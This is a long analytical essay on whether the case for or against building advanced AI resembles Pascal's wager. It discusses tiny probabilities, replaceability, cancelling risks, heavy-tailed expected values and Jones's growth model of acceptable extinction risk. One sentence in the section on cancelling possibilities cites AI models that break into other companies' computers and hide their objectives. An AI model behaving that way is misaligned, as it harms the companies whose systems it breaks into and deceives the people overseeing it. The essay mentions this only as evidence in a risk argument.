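The blog post *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* reports that when its author asked people who work in AI safety how likely they thought extinction was in the next decade, they gave answers such as 10%, 20% or 50%. None of them relied on a one-in-a-sextillion chance of saving septillions of future people. The author is less worried and guesses about 1%, roughly the share of people who have red hair.

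The hoped-for gains are also likely enough to pass the same test. Amodei and Musk think a good outcome is more likely than not, and even the 1% chance of success that a venture fund might give each start-up is well above any sensible threshold. A gain would have to be far less likely than that for its size to seem the only reason to pursue it.

Some philosophers object to the mugger's offer for reasons other than the low probability. Kaczmarek, in *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, compares the mugger with a warlord who, in exchange for your pocket change, will release medicine for millions of children if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn a week from now. Snow there is extremely unlikely, but Kaczmarek would pay her and not the mugger, because snow fits his understanding of how the world works and interdimensional magic doesn't. He proposes that people may ignore outcomes that could occur only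 under a model of the world they scarcely believe.

He adds that you can't ignore an outcome just because it is outlandish on one of the theories you take seriously. Suppose you are evenly split between two theories of physics. If the first is right, a device in your garage would destroy the world, and if the second is right, it would do nothing. You shouldn't switch it on, even though destruction would be outlandish on the second theory. Disagreement about superintelligence is a bit like this, since many researchers take seriously the possibility of machines that surpass people at everything, while others think it far-fetched. Someone undecided between these views can't ignore catastrophe as outlandish. Anyone confident that such machines are impossible can ignore it, but then can't count on the cures and abundance that only such machines could bring.

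At the probabilities people actually give, neither the gain from advanced AI nor the catastrophe is unlikely enough to dismiss on that ground alone. The objection to tiny probabilities does rule out the most extravagant versions of both, where the probability is invented and has twenty zeros after the decimal point. Someone can use it to dismiss only the catastrophe if they think catastrophe is fantastically unlikely and the gain isn't, but they need evidence for that difference.

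### When one actor hardly changes the outcome

A high risk of catastrophe doesn't mean that any particular person can do much about it. The philosopher Elliott Thornley illustrated this in April 2026 with a story in which God will toss a coin at the end of time, sending everyone to heaven if it lands heads and to hell if it lands tails. A stranger in an alley says he can make it land heads, and will if you give him your wallet. You think there is a one in a "bajillion" chance that he is telling the truth, but he points out that ten bajillion people's fates depend on the coin. When you object that this sounds like a Pascal's mugging, he replies that it can't be, because the chance of hell is 50%.

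The mugger's reply is no reason to hand over the wallet. The baseline risk is 50%, but the difference-making probability, the chance that paying him changes where people end up, is still one in a bajillion. Thornley concludes that people who defend work on AI safety have to argue that their work could avert a catastrophe, not just that the chance of one is high. He thinks they can make that case, because the situation is unsettled and most people are only a few acquaintances away from a president or the head of an AI laboratory.

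One reply is that small contributions add up. Suppose a million people could each raise the chance of heads by one in two million. If each refused to pay because one wallet hardly matters, the chance would stay at 50%, though together they could have made heads certain. AI safety may work the same way. If 10,000 people together lower the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, each accounts on average for a reduction of one in a million, which is the threshold Lewis suggests for ordinary prudence.

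Voting is a more familiar case. Lewis cites an estimate that, in an election with N voters, each voter's chance of deciding the result is between 1/N and 10/N, which is below one in a million in a big country. But the number of people who would benefit from a better government grows with the electorate, so voting remains worthwhile for someone who cares about all of them.

Another reply is that the complaint makes little sense for governments, which can tax, license or ban AI development and have a far larger chance of changing the outcome than any citizen. Thornley accepts this. However, work on AI safety can do harm, for instance by making dangerous systems easier to sell, whereas the stranger's offer can only help or do nothing. The relevant probability is therefore the chance that the work averts a catastrophe minus the chance that it causes one.

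Developers often make a similar argument in their own defence. If they stopped, they say, others would build the same technology anyway, so they add hardly anything to the danger. Let s be the amount by which a company raises the chance that anyone builds advanced AI. With q, G and L standing as before for the chance of catastrophe, the gain and the loss, the company's effect on the world is

s × [(1 − q) × G − q × L]

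If q is 10%, G is 100 and L is 2,000, the part in square brackets is 90 − 200 = −110. A company that is solely responsible for AI has an effect of −110, and one with a 1% share has an effect of −1.1. A smaller share makes the effect smaller but never turns a bad effect into a good one, because if rivals would build the dangerous system anyway, they would also find the cures.

The company's profits don't shrink in the same way, because its rivals wouldn't earn them on its behalf. Suppose it earns 5 for its shareholders. Subtracting the 1.1 leaves 3.9, so it could consistently go ahead. But its reason would be the money, and its executives couldn't justify the risk by talking about cancer. I think this is the least noticed consequence of the replaceability argument.

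The argument becomes much stronger if the company would behave differently from its rivals. Suppose that someone will build advanced AI whatever happens, and that this company's caution lowers the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 9.9%. Its effect is 0.1% of the difference between the good outcome and the bad one, or 0.001 × 2,100 = 2.1. If its presence instead speeds up the race and raises the chance to 10.1%, the effect is −2.1. The argument therefore depends on whether the company lowers the risk or raises it. Amodei's defence of Anthropic takes this form. Musk's remark that the race would happen without him shows only that his share in the outcome is small. A developer could also claim a gain of its own, such as a treatment for a rare disease, if no rival would pursue it.

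The replaceability argument also fails for the industry as a whole, because its companies together largely control the outcome, just as the million wallet-owners together control the coin. The only possible replacements the industry can cite are foreign competitors. For a single developer that behaves like its rivals, the complaint that it makes little difference shrinks the gain and the loss in the same proportion, but for governments and the whole industry it removes neither.

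### When opposite possibilities cancel

The oldest well-known reply to Pascal is that there are other gods. Diderot remarked that an imam could reason the same way. Someone who bets on the Christian God may lose an infinite reward from another god, and there might even be a god who saves only sceptics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* mention a "perverse master" who punishes those who bet on him and rewards those who don't. If every bet has an infinite reward, the infinities give no reason to choose one bet over another.

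Duncan, in *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager*, thinks this argument is incomplete. He imagines drawing a ball from an urn that holds one white ball and 999,999 black ones. One lottery ticket pays out if the ball is black, and another pays out if it is white. If the prize is a million dollars, everyone would choose the first ticket. It would be absurd to become indifferent between them when the prize rises to infinite happiness, even though both tickets then have the same infinite expected value. So a sceptic who proposes a god who rewards sceptics also has to say how likely that god is.

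Duncan therefore replaces infinity with a finite number, H, which can be as large as anyone likes. Betting on the Christian God is then better than not believing if the probability of a god who favours Christians exceeds that of one who favours sceptics by more than a threshold, which is the worldly value a believer gives up divided by H. Since H is enormous, the threshold is practically zero, and the slightest difference in probability decides the matter. Duncan still rejects the wager, because he thinks we can't tell from the evidence which of the two gods is more likely.

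Leben argues for building AI by cancelling one possible catastrophe against another. He accepts that AI might plausibly destroy humanity and that this might be an infinite loss, but humanity might also die out because it lacked AI. He takes this second possibility from an Isaac Asimov story in which people need a vast computer to escape the end of the universe. If both catastrophes are plausible, Leben argues, their infinite losses cancel out, and the remaining ordinary benefits of AI, such as an end to poverty and disease, strongly favour building it.

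Duncan's lottery tickets show what is missing. Leben asks whether each catastrophe is plausible enough to count, but not which is more probable. Let a be the chance that building AI causes extinction, b the chance that humanity goes extinct for lack of it, L the loss, and B the ordinary benefits of building. Building is better when

a − b < B / L

If a is larger than b and extinction is 10,000 times as bad as the ordinary benefits are good, the benefits can decide the matter only if the gap between a and b is less than 0.01 percentage points. If a is 10% and b is 1%, the gap is 9 percentage points, which is far too large. The worse the loss, the smaller the gap has to be. Yudkowsky made the same point about Pascal's mugging, that if the probabilities don't cancel exactly, the tiny difference between them dominates everything else.

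Leben's cancellation is also one-sided. He compares the risk of extinction with AI to the risk without it, but he compares the benefits of AI to a world that stays as it is. Without AI, people would presumably still cure diseases and get richer, so B should include only the benefits that AI adds.

Cancellation is sometimes the right response. A commenter on Lewis's essay proposed a reversal test, which is to ignore any reasoning that supports an action and its opposite equally well. A mugger might reward you for paying, but an unseen anti-mugger might reward you even more for refusing, and you have no more reason to believe in one than in the other. In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger wants a pint of beer and appeals to the minuscule chance that an everyday action could change humanity's whole future. The possibilities cancel here too, because buying him the beer is just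 as likely to change that future for the worse.

Very little evidence is needed to break the tie when the stakes are high enough. Readers of Yudkowsky's post argued about whether refusing the mugger makes the deaths more likely. One answered that it does, because the mugger said so and people keep their word more often than chance would predict. If that's right, the opposing possibilities don't fully cancel, and refusing the mugger needs some further justification.

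There is much more evidence about AI than a stranger's word. Models that break into other companies' computers and hide their objectives are evidence that building AI adds to the danger. How much AI could reduce other dangers depends on how large they are. The danger from asteroids is almost zero, but pandemics and nuclear war might be much more dangerous. Someone who thinks AI would prevent more catastrophes than it caused has a coherent case for building it, but that case depends on estimating both risks, not just on observing that both kinds of catastrophe are possible.

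If the evidence favours neither the extreme gain nor the extreme loss, the two cancel out, and the decision depends on ordinary gains and losses. If it favours one, the other only partly offsets it, and both still belong in the calculation.

### When nobody can estimate the probability

Many people who call AI risk Pascalian think the stated probability is made up, not that it is small. Narayanan and Kapoor develop this complaint in detail and argue that governments shouldn't base policy on estimates of the risk of extinction from AI.

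They describe three ways to defend a probability to a sceptic. The first is to count past cases. Insurers can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, but there is no record of similar planets from which to estimate the risk of extinction. The second is to use a theory. Astronomers have recorded thousands of small asteroid impacts and can extrapolate to large ones because physics links size to frequency, but there is no comparable theory for AI. That leaves the third, personal judgement, which varies enormously. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the probability of extinction at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it at least a hundred times lower.

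Track records can't show whose estimates of small probabilities to trust either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a forecast below 1%. Telling from their scores which was better would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate tiny risks for an entire career without anyone being able to prove it from the scores.

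This is a strong argument against treating 10% as a measurement, but a much weaker one for treating the risk as low, because an estimate with no reliable basis may be too low as well as too high. Narayanan and Kapoor also maintain that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. A reader replied that uncertainty applies in both directions, and asked how they could be confident about that. They promised to argue for it in a later essay, but it's hard to see how they could show what raises the risk without facing any of the difficulties they find in estimating it.

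The same three tests apply to hopes of vast benefit. Forecasts of modest benefits do fairly well on them. People have counted the drugs that earlier technologies produced, and Narayanan and Kapoor think AI's economic effects are more feasible to forecast than extinction, because forecasters can build up a track record on them. But no technology has ever ended disease or multiplied the world economy within a decade, so there are no past cases to count, and no theory links AlphaFold's success with proteins to the end of all illness.

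Narayanan and Kapoor give an example of an AI milestone that could be reached without the expected benefit. Forecasters on the website Metaculus put the chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040 at 96%. The forecasting question defined parity by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast, but thought exam results couldn't even show whether AI would replace workers. If they are right, exam results can hardly show that AI will bring abundance.

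The biases they describe affect forecasts of gains as well as catastrophes. They suspect AI researchers of exaggerating the danger because people who enter the field tend to believe already that AI will change the world. That belief should inflate hopes at least as much as fears, and people who sell AI have a financial reason to inflate hopes further. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* describes another source of error, the optimizer's curse: people who pick the best-looking option from a long list tend to pick one they have overestimated, and the overestimate tends to be larger when the estimates are more speculative. This applies both to donors choosing among projects to prevent extinction and to investors choosing among projects to eliminate the need for work.

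Narayanan and Kapoor offer a reason to demand more evidence about the loss than about the gain. They argue that a liberal state must justify limits on people's freedom with reasons those people could accept, so the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict AI. This argument applies to legislators but not to developers. Narayanan and Kapoor object only to using risk forecasts in public policy, and say the forecasts may be useful to companies and other private decision-makers. A company deciding whether to build a dangerous system still needs some view of the danger.

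British safety regulation, by contrast, usually puts the burden of controlling a risk on whoever creates it. Where the likelihood of harm is uncertain, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) may give more attention to how bad the harm would be. The owner of a chemical plant who told HSE that nobody could estimate the chance of an explosion would not expect permission to keep operating. Which approach suits AI depends partly on whether one sees a developer as a citizen whose freedom is at stake or as the owner of the plant, and both views have some merit.

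Because the numbers are unreliable, neither the vast gain nor extinction can be part of a precise calculation, but this does not show that either is unlikely. Forecasts of faster drug discovery, cheaper software, and more hacking and fraud can still be included, because they resemble things that have happened before.

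## When extreme gains and extreme losses leave the expected value undefined

Better estimates might not settle whether advanced AI is worth the risk. If the possible gains and losses grow as fast as their probabilities shrink, the expected value can be undefined even for someone who knows every probability exactly. They could get any total they liked by choosing where to stop counting gains and where to stop counting losses, and it is easy to stop much sooner for losses.

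### A coin game with no fair price

The oldest example goes back to a letter that the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli wrote in 1713. In the St Petersburg game, a player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. She wins $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each prize is twice as large as the one before and half as likely, so every step adds the same amount to the expected value:

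½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

The sum grows without limit, so someone who maximises expected value should pay any finite price to play, even though she has a 75% chance of winning $4 or less.

No real bank can pay unlimited prizes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* explains that capping the prizes makes the expected value finite, but that value then depends on the cap. The game is worth $31 if the largest prize is about $1 billion, and $41 if it is about $1 trillion.

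A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of extreme outcomes falls more slowly than exponentially as the outcomes get larger. Not every heavy tail produces an infinite expected value. The St Petersburg game has an expected value of $51 if the coin lands heads 51% of the time, and an infinite expected value if the coin is fair. Telling those two coins apart with any confidence would take about 10,000 tosses, and there are far fewer examples than that of a new technology transforming the world.

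If the player pays those amounts instead of winning them, every step subtracts 1, and no finite fee would compensate her for playing. Suppose she has to play both games, with a separate coin for each. If she adds one gain and one loss at a time, the total stays at zero. If she adds two gains for every loss, it rises without limit, and if she adds two losses for every gain, it falls without limit. All three methods eventually include every outcome exactly once.

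### The Pasadena game

Pairing equal gains and losses seems the natural way to add up that combination. *Vexing expectations* (Nover and Hájek, 2004) describes a game with no such pairs. The player again tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, on toss n. If n is odd, she wins 2ⁿ/n, and if n is even, she pays 2ⁿ/n.

| First heads on toss | Probability | Payoff | Contribution to the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
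| 1 | 1/2 | +2 | +1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | −2 | −1/2 |
| 3 | 1/8 | +8/3 | +1/3 |
| 4 | 1/16 | −4 | −1/4 |
| 5 | 1/32 | +32/5 | +1/5 |

The contributions settle at about 0.69 when added in this order. If each gain is followed by two losses instead of one, the same numbers settle at about 0.35. The order affects the total because the gains alone add up to infinity and so do the losses. To reach a total of 2, for example, we can add the first eight gains, which come to 2.02, then subtract the first loss, add more gains until the total passes 2 again, subtract the next loss, and continue. This eventually includes every outcome, and the total settles at 2 because the contributions keep shrinking. The same method works for any other number.

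Nover and Hájek argue against using the order of the tosses to settle the game's value. If someone wrote each payoff on a card, dropped the cards and picked them up in a different order, the game would be the same, so its value shouldn't change. The possible outcomes of advanced AI don't even have a natural order.

This is a problem for anyone who says that the expected value of advanced AI is obviously positive, or obviously negative, if their argument depends on outcomes that grow without limit in both directions. The expected value may be undefined, and so neither positive nor negative. They could still be right if one tail is much thinner than the other. If the losses have a finite expected value and the gains have an infinite one, the total is positive and infinite. If it's the other way around, the total is negative and infinite. But they need evidence that one tail is thin enough to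 have a finite expected value.

They can't avoid the problem by calling heavy tails unlikely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an argument by Hájek and Michael Smithson that any probability above zero of playing the St Petersburg game gives a choice infinite expected value. So a 1% chance that AI's gains have this kind of tail and a 1% chance that its losses do are enough to make the total undefined. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009) proves a similar result for an idealised AI agent. If the agent's utility has no upper limit that a computer could calculate, its expected utility is either infinite or undefined, because some possible environment fits everything the agent has observed and still gives an enormous reward. The same theorem applies to losses, so if utility has no limit in either direction, expected utility must be undefined.

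Philosophers disagree about what to do when the expected value is undefined. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) allows a person to choose either the Pasadena game or a guaranteed 100, because their expected values can't be compared and neither option stochastically dominates the other. Kenny Easwaran points out that if someone fixes a large number of plays in advance, the average payoff will almost certainly be close to 0.69, and he suggests using that figure. Alexander (2011), in *Expectations and choiceworthiness*, objects that such an average may be a very poor measure of a single play. That objection seems especially strong for AI, since humanity can't average its results over many attempts.

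One option can still be better than another when their expected values are undefined. The Altadena game pays one dollar more than the Pasadena game whatever happens, so anyone should prefer it. Mark Colyvan's proposal explains this preference by comparing the two options outcome by outcome and adding up the differences, which here are always one dollar. A safety measure that slightly improves every outcome of AI is worth having by this method, even if nobody can say what AI is worth overall. The method doesn't settle whether to build AI, because the differences between building and not building may also have two heavy tails.

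### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman reached an infinite result for losses without using a contrived game. His 2009 paper, *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, considers how much people today should give up to guarantee one extra unit of consumption about two centuries from now. That unit will matter more to people then if they are poorer. If the curvature of utility is 2, halving someone's consumption makes an extra unit four times as valuable to them.

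Suppose the growth of consumption follows a bell curve and everyone knows its width. Extreme poverty is then so improbable that the expected value of the extra unit is finite. In reality, people have to estimate the width from a limited record, and the true width may be larger than they estimate. Averaging over the possible widths turns the bell curve into a Student-t distribution, which looks almost the same in the middle but has a heavy tail.

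Each further halving of consumption multiplies the value of the extra unit by four, while its probability falls only as a power of the number of halvings, so the product of value and probability eventually grows without limit. With the tenth power, for example, the product is proportional to about 0.0001 after ten halvings, 0.1 after 20 and 2,000 after 30. More data raises the power and delays this growth, but no finite amount of data prevents it. Weitzman called this result the dismal theorem.

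Thirty halvings would leave people with a billionth of today's consumption, and they would die well before it fell that far. Weitzman therefore sets a floor below which nobody survives, and derives it from how much people would pay to reduce their risk of death. The floor is about 1% of today's consumption if they value survival at 100 times a year's consumption, and about 0.1% if they value civilisation at 1,000 times.

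The floor removes the infinity, but the answer now depends on how high the floor is set. Weitzman calculates that with the lower floor, people should give up about 83% of their consumption to avoid a 0.5% chance of a life-ending catastrophe. With the higher floor, the same formula gives 33%.

### What the theorem needs

William Nordhaus, who pioneered the economics of climate change, thinks these conditions are very strong. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he objects to utility that falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. A society with such a utility function would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were one in 10¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰. He would rather treat near-zero consumption as extremely but not infinitely bad.

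A heavy tail isn't enough by itself either. In Nordhaus's simplified version, the probability that consumption falls below a low level c is proportional to cᵃ, so a smaller a means a heavier tail. The expected loss of utility is infinite only if

γ ≥ 1 + a

where γ is the curvature of utility. To estimate a, he looked at falls in output over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Most of his estimates lie between about 2.3 and 4.5. If a is 3, γ has to be at least 4, which he considers higher than people's observed aversion to risk. The margin is smaller for the value of an extra unit of consumption, which is what Weitzman's theorem is about. That becomes infinite once γ reaches a, and the estimates for the very worst disasters put a at about 2.3, not far above the 2 that Weitzman uses.

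Nordhaus's data are a sensible guide to wars and depressions but a poor one to human extinction, because people survived in every country in his sample, and most of those countries could trade with or get help from countries that were doing better. He also points out that the theorem doesn't include policies. If nothing anyone does can prevent the worst outcomes, they shouldn't affect the decision, however bad they are.

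In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), a reply to an earlier version of these objections, Weitzman agreed that the infinity is easy to remove. But he argued that the amount worth paying to avoid catastrophe still depends heavily on how an economist thins or cuts off the tail. This version of his argument seems stronger, and it doesn't require anything to be infinite.

### Is there a matching result for gains?

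Weitzman assumes that welfare has an upper limit but that losses have no meaningful limit. Whether consumption gains can produce a mirror image of his theorem depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value. The table shows the largest possible changes in utility, on the standard scale, from a starting consumption of 1.

| Curvature of utility (γ) | Most that extra consumption can add | Most that lost consumption can cost |
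|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | No limit | 2 |
| 1 | No limit | No limit |
| 2 | 1 | No limit |

With a curvature of 2, halving a person's consumption lowers utility by as much as infinite wealth would raise it, so no tail of gains, however heavy, can make expected utility infinite. With a curvature of 0.5, the loss is limited instead. It is never more than 2, while the uncertainty in Weitzman's model makes the expected gain infinite. With a curvature of exactly 1, each doubling of consumption adds as much utility as each halving removes, and the expected gain and expected loss are both finite after a few observations.

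Diminishing marginal utility is therefore a reason for caution here too, but only when the hoped-for gain is extra wealth. If the gain is a vast number of additional happy lives, each new person starts with little, so their total value needn't level off as more lives are added.

### Heavy tails in discussions of AI

Weitzman listed "runaway computer systems" among about half a dozen possible catastrophes that might deserve the same analysis. In 2009 he felt that none of the others was nearly as critical as climate change. He was less worried about asteroids and genetically modified crops because there is a long record of asteroid strikes and genetic mutations. AI has no such record, so by his criterion it now looks more like climate change than like asteroids. Nordhaus mentioned "robotic enslavement", along with asteroids and financial meltdowns, as a reason to keep paying attention to unlikely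 extreme outcomes.

Infinite totals also appear in economic models of AI. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a planner deciding whether to build transformative AI. In some cases, welfare without AI is already infinite, so the planner refuses to risk extinction, however fast AI would make the economy grow. Elsewhere in the model, the planner tolerates far more risk when the utility of consumption has no upper limit. Both results depend heavily on how the model treats extremely large totals, so they are weak evidence about AI itself.

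### Where each tail is cut off

Suppose a project combines the St Petersburg game with a version in which the payouts are losses. Each doubling of the possible gain adds $1 million to the expected value, and each doubling of the possible loss subtracts the same amount.

| Doublings of gains counted | Doublings of losses counted | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 40 | 40 | 0 |
| 40 | 10 | +30 |
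| 10 | 40 | −30 |

The two tails have the same shape, yet a project that cost 10 would be worth +20 or −40 depending on where its assessor stopped counting gains and losses. The enthusiast in the third row ignores every loss above 1,024, which has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of occurring, but counts a gain with about a one-in-a-trillion chance. Slightly heavier tails make the difference far larger. If both coins land heads only 40% of the time, the enthusiast's cut-offs give about +5,850.

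Limited liability cuts off an investor's losses in this way, but it does nothing to limit humanity's.

A limit on what can physically happen is probably the easiest cut-off to defend, as long as it covers the same people for gains and losses. Someone who counts only the eight billion people alive today can cap the deaths at that number, but can't then include the happiness of trillions of future people in the gains. If those future people count, the losses from extinction include their lives too. A long and miserable future, like the one Pettigrew describes, could be even worse than extinction.

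A limit on value is harder to set. *Bliss, Catastrophe, and Rational Policy* observes that gambles with infinite expected utility are inconsistent with the axioms of expected utility theory, so one must either exclude such heavy-tailed gambles or limit utility. The paper explores utility scales with both an upper and a lower limit, which guarantee a finite expected value. But someone must still choose how far each limit is from the present level of utility, and that choice can determine whether the gains outweigh the losses, just as the number of doublings did.

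In 1777 the naturalist Buffon argued that people could disregard any outcome with a probability below about one in 10,000, because a healthy man of 56 ignores his chance of dying within a day, which was about that high. In the combined game, this rule cuts off both tails after 13 doublings and gives an expected value of zero. The figure is arbitrary, since the fact that men of 56 ignore a risk doesn't show that anyone ought to ignore it. Nicholas Smith's version lets the threshold vary between gambles but applies the same threshold to gains and losses within each gamble.

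Nordhaus suggests a practical test that doesn't require choosing the right cut-off in advance. A city writing its building codes might first plan for earthquakes with at least a 1% chance of happening each year, then lower the cut-off to 0.1%, and then to 0.01%. If the safe distance from the fault settles at about 100 metres, the rarer earthquakes don't affect the decision. If it keeps growing, to 200 metres and then 400 and 1,000, the decision depends on which cut-off the city chooses.

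For AI, one would move the cut-off outwards for gains and losses together. By most of the estimates quoted earlier, human extinction and cures for major diseases are likely enough to include from the start. Later steps would add immortality, the settlement of other galaxies and endless suffering. If the verdict changed with each step, neither supporters nor opponents of building advanced AI could call their answer obvious.

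## How large a gain would justify a given risk of extinction

If we set aside infinities and other extravagant outcomes, the question becomes how high a risk of extinction would be worth taking for much faster economic growth. The economist Charles Jones answers it with standard tools from growth economics in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a 2023 working paper published in a journal the following year. For the same AI, his answer ranges from 2% to 33%, depending on the curvature of utility (γ), which measures how fast extra consumption loses value as people grow richer.

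### When to switch the AI off

In Jones's simpler model, a planner acting for everyone chooses how many years to run an advanced AI before shutting it down permanently. Each year raises consumption by about 10% and carries a 1% risk of killing everybody. To simplify the mathematics, Jones assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at once and that, if humanity survives, consumption stays constant forever after.

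Let g be the growth rate, δ the yearly risk of extinction and T the number of years. If today's consumption is 1 and being dead has a utility of zero, the planner chooses T to maximise

e^(−δT) × u(c), where c = e^(gT)

The first part is the chance of survival and the second is the utility of what survivors consume. Suppose the AI has been running for a while and she is considering one more short stretch. Per unit of time, this adds a risk δ of losing u(c), which is everything that life is worth. It also raises consumption by g × c, and each extra unit is worth u′(c), the marginal utility. Carrying on is worthwhile while g × c × u′(c) is greater than δ × u(c), so she should stop when

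u(c) / [c × u′(c)] = g / δ

The left-hand side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones sets it at 6 for the average American today, because a year of life is worth about $250,000 by the usual estimates and average consumption is about $40,000. The right-hand side is 10% divided by 1%, or 10. The planner should therefore run the AI until people are rich enough to value a year of life at ten years' consumption.

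Life becomes more valuable in these terms as people grow richer, because an extra dollar matters less to them but they would still lose everything by dying. With logarithmic utility (γ = 1), the value of a year of life is 6 + log c, which reaches 10 when consumption, c, has risen 55-fold. With γ = 2, the value is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption has risen by only 57%.

| γ | Years of running the AI | Consumption afterwards (today = 1) | Total risk of extinction |
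|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2%, g/δ falls to 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so it's best not to start for any of these values of γ.

### Why infinite wealth buys so little

The effect of γ is easier to see in a one-off gamble that uses Jones's utility functions but is separate from the results in his table. Suppose pressing a button will either kill everyone or make everyone infinitely rich, and that if nobody presses it, consumption stays at today's level forever.

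| Consumption (today = 1) | Utility, γ = 1 | Utility, γ = 2 | Utility, γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 6.69 | 6.5 | 6.38 |
| 10 | 8.30 | 6.9 | 6.495 |
| Infinite | No limit | 7 | 6.5 |

With γ = 2, pressing the button trades a utility of 6 for a chance at 7. If p is the risk of extinction, pressing is better only when (1 − p) × 7 is greater than 6, so p must be below 1 in 7, or about 14%. With γ = 3, wealth can raise utility to at most 6.5, and the limit falls to 1 in 13, or about 8%.

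Ten times today's consumption already raises utility nine-tenths of the way from 6 to 7. If the button offered only that, the highest acceptable risk of extinction would be 13% instead of 14%. If utility is bounded in this way, raising the promised wealth from ten times today's to a trillion times therefore adds almost nothing to the case for a risky project. Whether utility should be bounded is the subject of the philosophical dispute about timidity and recklessness. Logarithmic utility has no upper limit, so infinite wealth would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds that unappealing, and it's hard to disagree.

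Small differences in γ greatly change the acceptable risk. The limit for the button is 1/[1 + 6(γ − 1)], which is 1 in 4 when γ is 1.5. Growiec and Prettner consider 1.5 realistic in *The Economics of p(doom)*, but their model gives a far lower limit at that value. It compares 30% growth after AI takes over the economy with 1.75% growth otherwise, and discounts the future at 3% a year. Their planner accepts an immediate extinction risk of up to about 45% with logarithmic utility, but only 0.28% with γ = 1.5 and about 1 in 87,000 with γ = 2.

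Most of this gap comes from how much they assume life is worth today. Their utility function gives life no value at a minimum level of consumption, and their results imply that people now consume about 47,000 times that minimum. With γ = 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 years' consumption, compared with Jones's six. Few people would give up nearly that much to live another year, so 0.28% is probably much too low.

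People might also gamble for knowledge. In *Should GPT exist?* (2023), Aaronson, a computer scientist then working on safety at OpenAI, coined the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of existential catastrophe that someone would accept for everyone to learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions, as far as they have answers. He said that his own might be as high as 0.02. If that is his limit, he values the answers at about 2% of what extinction would destroy.

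Some readers took the 0.02 as Aaronson's estimate of the danger. In a follow-up, *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, he explained that he had meant the risk he would accept, and then gave an estimate too. He put the chance that the race to build generative AI plays a central part in human extinction at about 2%, and the chance that it plays a central part in saving humanity at about the same or higher. His estimate of the danger happens to match the risk he would accept, but the two can differ. Someone with a Faust parameter of 2% can still oppose building AI because they put the danger at 30%, the figure one commenter told Aaronson he should use.

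### Longer lives as an exception

Jones's second model has a single, immediate risk of extinction and a more realistic alternative to AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which implies a life expectancy of 100. The table shows the highest risk the planner should accept under each of four assumptions about what AI might bring.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
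|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

The limits for infinite consumption are lower than those for the button because here people would grow richer even without AI. Ordinary growth of 2% a year lowers the limit from 1 in 7 to 1 in 14 for γ = 2, and from 1 in 13 to 1 in 39 for γ = 3.

When γ is 2 or 3, halving the death rate raises the limit far more than any amount of money does, though infinite consumption does more when γ is close to 1. Jones explains that longer lives are "in the same units" as extinction risk, since both concern whether people are alive, and extra years don't lose value the way extra dollars do. The planner discounts future well-being by 2% a year, half of which is the death rate. If AI halves the death rate, the discount rate falls to 1.5%, which makes a steady stream of well-being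 worth a third more. A 25% risk of losing the whole stream cancels that gain, because 0.75 × 4/3 is 1. So when γ is 3, longer lives account for 25 of the 26.9 percentage points, and infinite wealth adds less than two.

This result most helps people who want to build advanced AI quickly. Unless they think γ is close to 1, their case is stronger if they argue from progress against cancer and ageing than from abundance. Nick Bostrom has since built a model mostly around gains in life expectancy.

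### The weight of future generations

In Jones's simpler model, caring about future generations does not change how cautious a planner is. Every future person would gain from the extra consumption and lose from extinction, so the number of future people cancels out.

In the second model, discounting the future less can either lower or raise the limit on acceptable extinction risk. If AI brings only infinite consumption, a planner who discounts the future much less has a limit of 3.1% rather than 7.1% for γ = 2. Later generations would have been rich anyway, so they have little to gain from AI and a great deal to lose from extinction. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change in discounting raises the limit from 30% to 91%, because every later generation would live longer too.

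Jones recognises that a lower death rate with the same birth rate makes the population grow faster, which might explain the 91%. He therefore gives another example in which the same number of people are born each year and nobody discounts the future. In that example, if AI doubled the length of every life, a planner who adds up everyone's well-being would accept a risk of extinction of up to 50%.

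A weakness of this example is its assumption that people would never live longer without AI. If ordinary medicine would achieve the same gain a century later, and humanity would otherwise last 10,000 years, doing without AI would mean losing half the well-being of one century, or about 0.5% of the total. The acceptable risk would then fall from 50% to about 0.5%. The longer the future one cares about, the more it matters whether people would eventually get the benefits without AI.

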